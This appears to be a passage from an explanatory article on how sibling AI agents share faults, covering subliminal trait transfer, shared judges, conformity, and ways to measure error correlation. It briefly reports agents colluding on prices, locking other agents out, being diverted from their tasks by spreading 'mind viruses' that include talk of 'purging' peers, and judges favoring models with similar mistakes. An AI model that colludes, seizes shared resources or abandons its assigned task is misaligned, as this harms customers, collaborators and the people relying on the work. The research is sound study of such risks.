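A common base is therefore not necessary, but it made transfer through number lists much stronger and more reliable. When the student was instead trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This may be partly because those probabilities include those of animal names, since removing the names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer. Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million parameters, so the effect might be weaker or stronger in current models.

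Models can pass on errors by the same route as a harmless fondness for cats. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed from teacher to student in seven of eight models. The shift ranged from almost nothing to roughly 10 percentage points. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. When a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones.

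Sibling agents that debate and then train on the resulting text could pass traits in the same way, and a filter that looks for suspicious content would miss them. But in these experiments a trait passes from one teacher to one student or along a chain, so they don't establish how quickly it would spread among peers that all learn from each other.

### The judge as a common source

A shared reward can directly give every agent the same fault. Kenton and colleagues' judge favoured long critiques, so training with it would have rewarded any critic for writing at length.

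The influence can also be much less obvious. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The judge was normally the student's base model, with the preference added by a prompt or by fine-tuning. The student learned only from the scores and never saw anything the judge wrote, but its preference still moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of the 46 usable combinations of models, animals and types of list.

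The effect was small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student still named the same animal. Kim and Choi then gave the judges preferences for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these preferences appeared in the student's answers. They detected no transfer of animal preferences when the judge and student came from different model families. A judge from another family might therefore be safer for a population of sibling agents, though it could still have its own faults and reward every agent for sharing them.

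### Imitation without training

Agents can also pick up faults from what the others say. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), each agent in a group supports one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees what all the others think and gives its opinion again. The agents all run on the same model and aren't told to agree. In some groups, this process drew the agents away from the position they would naturally have coordinated on, though this did not happen with every pair of opinions.

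An idea can also include a reason for agents to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that spread between agents in small communities and diverted them to goals unrelated to their original task. With some harmful versions, agents discussed converting or "purging" others that had not yet adopted the idea.

In the coding experiment in *Mind Viruses*, the idea spread mainly through the agents' conversations, so a developer could remove it by restarting the agents with empty histories, unless the agents had already been trained on those conversations.

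### Copies of one model in company

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments that put copies of its models into the same environment. In an early attempt to have agents build a game together, 18 of 30 gave their separate code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in another group could each make anything impressive, and more than half chose either a program for drawing realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

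Identical decisions can do more damage than a duplicated name when agents share something scarce. One group of agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which greatly reduced their rewards.

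Agents that behave alike can also benefit at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at equal cost, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Sellers built on different models might also have learned to do this, since high prices benefited all of them. It's hard to say how much the shared model contributed without comparing copies of one model with a mix of models.

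Another experiment gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent held private facts that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17–36% of the time, because agents failed to share what they knew or gave way to an apparent consensus. Groups of people make the same mistake, so the agents' common origin isn't the only explanation.

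Newer models did better in several of these tests:

- Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time in the experiment with private facts.
- When one of four sources repeatedly lied about which route to take, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly even as the lies became more frequent. The Sonnet models fell to 62%.
- In a test where three agents had instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages, 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

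The improvement was uneven. Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and greater skill let them do this faster. In large coding projects, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the conflicts that older models had, mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

Copies can also learn to divide up work. In one experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. Some built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The Mythos Preview group found 266 flaws, including 12 of the 21 found by agents that had worked separately on assigned parts of the code. This shows that copies can behave differently when they can see what the others are doing, but not which flaws all of them would miss.

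Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more than these agents did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### When training together makes it worse

Joint training can make a group's errors more alike even as every member improves. The five agents that succeed or fail together on half of the questions are each right 80% of the time, and their majority is right 87.1% of the time. If training rewards each agent for matching the majority and succeeds completely, every agent will be right 87.1% of the time. A developer who tests them one by one will see a clear gain. But the agents will now all fail on the same questions, so a vote will add nothing and no agent will disagree when the others are wrong.

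Copying the winners of a population has a similar effect, since any fault in the winner passes to all its copies.

Private conventions can also hide faults, because two agents that regularly train together can adapt to each other's mistakes and earn full reward without correcting them.

Training on disagreements can't correct a mistake that every agent makes. In the voting example, the majority was wrong on 12.9% of the questions before training, and all five agents were wrong on 10.0%. So in more than three quarters of the group's mistakes, no agent had the right answer for the others to learn from. If the agents' errors had been independent, this would have happened in fewer than 1% of the group's mistakes.

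### When it can expose faults

Training together is more useful when some agents are rewarded for finding other agents' mistakes, as AlphaStar's exploiters were. The 200 preliminary tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment were likely to miss rare faults. Many of the faulty programs failed on roughly 419 inputs in a million, and a program with that failure rate has only about an 8% chance of failing any of 200 random tests. An agent rewarded for each failure it found could learn to try unusual arrangements of points, such as three that lie almost on a line, and would probably expose the circle mistake much sooner.

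Even then, the agent that proposes the test will mark the faulty program as correct if it works out the expected answer with the same wrong formula. Ron and colleagues caught the mistake because they compared every program with a separate reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests of its own.

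## How difference between agents is measured and restored

A population of agents can behave in varied ways and still make the same mistakes, as the three booking agents did, so a developer has to measure behavioural diversity and error diversity separately.

### Distance between policies

Where agents choose from a short list of actions, the most direct measure compares the probabilities they give to each one. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the total variation distance is

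$$d(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi_1(a\mid s)-\pi_2(a\mid s)\big|\Big],$$

which is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. If one agent turns left at a fork 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, their distance at the fork is 0.6.

Counting how often two agents act differently is simpler, but it would make two agents with the same random policy seem different. Both measures also depend on which situations the developer includes. Two drivers who differ only in emergencies will seem almost identical if nearly all the recorded driving is routine.

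### Similarity of open-ended answers

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to list their probabilities, so researchers usually convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used this method on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with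 our".

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) took answers from 43 of the original models and paired those that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, length and style. Between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

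Some convergence remains after this correction, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be, so the evidence shows that models often repeat the same ideas but not that they do so more than people.

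### When both agents are wrong

Errors are easier to compare when each question has a correct answer. Suppose two agents answer 100 questions with four options each, with these results:

| | Second agent right | Second agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First agent right | 72 | 8 |
| First agent wrong | 8 | 12 |

Suppose also that they choose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both get wrong. They then agree on 50% of those questions, whereas two agents picking at random among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.

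*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to more than 350 models. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed.

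In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm rank applicants with a language model and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been independent, $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some of these applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, so shared errors explain only part of the gap.

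Agreement when both are wrong does not show how often two agents fail together. Error consistency does, and it adjusts for chance:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both agents get right or both get wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}=0.84$ and $c_{\text{exp}}=0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$, so $k=0.5$. Agents whose errors are independent score 0 on average.

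Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected this with a measure called CAPA. It has the same form, but its observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x),$$

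where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$. For four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\tfrac13(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2),$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities given to the correct option. If the two agents in the example are certain of every answer, they agree on 78 questions and would agree on about 65 by chance, so CAPA is $(0.78-0.653)/(1-0.653)\approx0.37$.

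Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In another experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. This result supports training agents together, but only if they already differ.

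### The effective number of agents

Suppose each pair of agents in a group has an error correlation of $r$. In the example above, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{0.12-0.2\times0.2}{0.2\times0.8}=0.5.$$

A group of $n$ such agents is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones, in the sense that averaging their results reduces random error by the same amount. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.6 count as $10/6.4\approx1.6$ agents. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.7 here. The formula is only a guide to how well a vote will work, because a vote among three or more agents also depends on how often they all fail at once, and pairwise correlations don't settle that.

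Errors can be very highly correlated even between models from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events that had already been decided. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so by the formula the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The outcomes may have been in some models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three forecasts were confident and correct, but the average correlation was almost the same without them. That check would miss outcomes that were in the training data of only one or two of the models.

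A more serious problem is that each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people independently picked random forecasts between 40% and 60%, both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. If half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99, even though their forecasts were unrelated. Part of the correlation among the three models therefore comes from the shared outcome. A fairer test would compute the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not.

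In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.96 for daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three made a call on the same stock, they nearly always said to buy, so they were right or wrong together. But the calculation leaves out days when any of the models recommended holding, which hides some of their disagreement. It also covers only 24 large US-listed stocks over nine months.

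### Hard questions can look like shared faults

Agents may fail together only because some questions are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. The new analysis estimates the probability that model $j$ gets item $i$ right as

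$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1)=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how much ability matters for it, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. The researchers then measured the correlation between the errors that this formula left unexplained. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so an especially tempting wrong answer counted as difficulty too. On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared and some of it became slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it shrank substantially.

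Allowing for question difficulty can shrink or reverse an estimate of how much two agents' errors overlap beyond chance. Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If all the questions were equally hard and the agents' errors were independent, both would fail on about 4. But if 50 of the questions are so easy that neither agent gets any wrong, each agent's 20 errors fall among the other 50, and independent errors would overlap on $50\times0.4^2=8$. If the agents actually fail together on 8 questions, the excess of 4 disappears. If they fail together on 6, an excess of 2 becomes a shortfall of 2, which means their errors on the hard questions differ more than chance would predict.

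The opposite mistake is also possible, because the analysis estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results. Suppose four siblings all fail the same 20 questions and get the other 80 right. Without other agents for comparison, those 20 questions look impossibly hard and the other 80 trivial. Difficulty then seems to explain all the results, and the siblings appear to have no faults in common.

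Now add four unrelated agents, each of which fails on 20% of the questions in both sets:

| Questions | Siblings' failure rate | Unrelated agents' failure rate | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 that the siblings fail | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| The other 80 | 0% | 20% | 10% |

With difficulty estimated from all eight agents, two siblings should fail together on about $20\times0.6^2+80\times0.1^2=8$ questions, but they fail together on 20. Jo and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where OpenAI's models seemed independent of one another until the researchers added models from other companies. Anyone who tests a trained population only against its own members could likewise mistake similar agents for independent ones.

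Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of questions and abilities can explain away any pattern of shared errors. How much to adjust for these factors therefore depends on the purpose. A client who wants a reliable second opinion should use the unadjusted rate of joint failure, because a mistake that both agents make does the same damage whatever caused it. A developer deciding whether to pay for a second base model needs the adjusted figure, since the same questions may be hard for a new model too.

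The reanalysis does not show that models are independent. The HELM models may all be too similar for the analysis to detect what they share. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models fell into groups that seemed to reflect developer and model family more than strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some excess similarity was real. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty also doesn't seem to explain why more accurate models are more alike.

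### What can restore difference

Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, but the differences it produces may be shallow. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors in five new ways, such as telling them to play a poet who avoids clichés. The answers' embeddings became more varied, and under the strongest rewordings the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

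Agents can become more alike when they talk to one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared teams of up to 30 copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 agents that each revised their own answers alone gave about six effectively different answers, while 30 that debated gave about 1.8. The teams were similarly accurate, but debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens per effective agent.

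Using different base models is the best-supported way to restore difference between agents. When Bertalanič and Fortuna mixed Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the limit on the effective number of agents rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on difficult multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on arithmetic problems. These figures measure how varied the answers are, whether or not they are correct, so agents that all answered correctly would count as one. Sela's AI Council also divided its votes more evenly when its evaluators used different models.

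The gain from using different base models is limited because separately developed models still make many of the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average pair of models agreed on wrong answers about 30 percentage points more often than chance, and having the same company and architecture raised agreement by about 14 points in total. Each extra base model also needs far more memory than an extra adapter, and a developer cannot blend or swap adapters between different bases.

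Separate training data can also help, provided the data contain what the agents need to learn. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for programs that sort cases into two classes. If one program has a 20% chance of misclassifying a particular case, three programs, each trained on an independent sample of the same size, will all misclassify it $0.2^3=0.8\%$ of the time. This takes three times as much data. If the developer instead divides a fixed dataset into three, each program learns from less data and may be less accurate.

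Retraining on the same data with new random seeds requires no extra data, but it helps only when the mistake depends on the seed. It can't make up for a kind of case that is missing from the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 is self-employed in an unusual way. A sample of 1,000 applications has a 37% chance of including nobody like this, and every lender that trains on that sample may reject such people. With 3,000 applications, the chance falls to 5%. Agents built from the same base model similarly share any gaps in its pretraining data, unless their fine-tuning data fill them.

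A mechanical verifier makes better use of differences between agents than a majority vote does, because it can pick out a correct answer even if only one agent gives it, while a vote succeeds only if most agents are right. The two agents in the table of 100 questions are each right on 80, and a verifier could choose a correct answer on 88. Both agents are wrong on the other 12, where the verifier can reject their answers but an agent would have to supply a new one. Mechanical verification works only for claims that a program can check, and putting a claim into that form can take a lot of work.

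There is little direct evidence that different rewards or training partners make agents' errors less correlated. Different rewards can change what agents pay attention to, and in AlphaStar's league, exploiter agents rewarded for finding weaknesses in the others helped them improve. But designing separate rewards takes effort, and a badly chosen reward gives an agent new faults. Training with varied partners requires more runs or more play. Cross-play tests show that it keeps agents from relying on private conventions, but partners built from the same base model may never expose a mistake they all inherited from it.

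Training could also penalise joint errors directly. Cohen and colleagues suggest this as future work and did not test it. One possible reward for agent $i$ is

$$R_i=c_i-\lambda(1-c_i)w_{-i},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong, $w_{-i}$ is the fraction of other agents that are wrong, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 if everyone else is right and −1 if everyone else is wrong. Agents therefore gain most from learning to solve questions that the whole group fails. Like *MADA-RL*'s reward for critics, this one needs an answer key and cannot help with a question that no agent ever gets right. An agent might also neglect questions that its peers already answer well.

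### A test for a trained population

Suppose a developer has trained eight sibling agents together and wants to know whether they have become different in a useful way. A good test could run as follows:

1. Train eight more agents from the same base model separately, with the same data and computation. Without this group, the developer can't tell what the agents gained from training together.
2. Add models from several other companies, so that the siblings' shared faults don't pass for difficult questions.
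3. Write new questions that a program can check, including rare cases and subjects outside the training data.
4. Ask each question several times with different wording, and rotate the order of any answer options. Count an error only if it persists.
5. Measure how differently the agents behave, how strongly their errors correlate, and how many questions all eight fail. Report the error figures with and without an adjustment for difficulty.

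Rotating the answer options keeps a preference for one letter from being mistaken for a shared gap in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such preferences were the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill, mostly because of one small model.

Here are invented results for two populations whose members are all 80% accurate:

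| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between policies | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Error correlation | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Effective number of agents | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Questions that all eight fail | 11% | 2% |

The first population looks more varied, but the second would give better second opinions. If the separately trained agents scored as well as the second population, training together would not explain the result.

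The developer could also plant faults by teaching the base model several false rules before copying it, such as that a certain programming function sorts a list in descending order when it sorts in ascending order. Every sibling would then start with the same known mistakes. After training, the developer could count how many agents still made each one. If the agents trained together had corrected more of these mistakes than those trained separately, joint training would have exposed faults the siblings inherited. If all eight still made the same mistakes in different styles, their diversity would be superficial.
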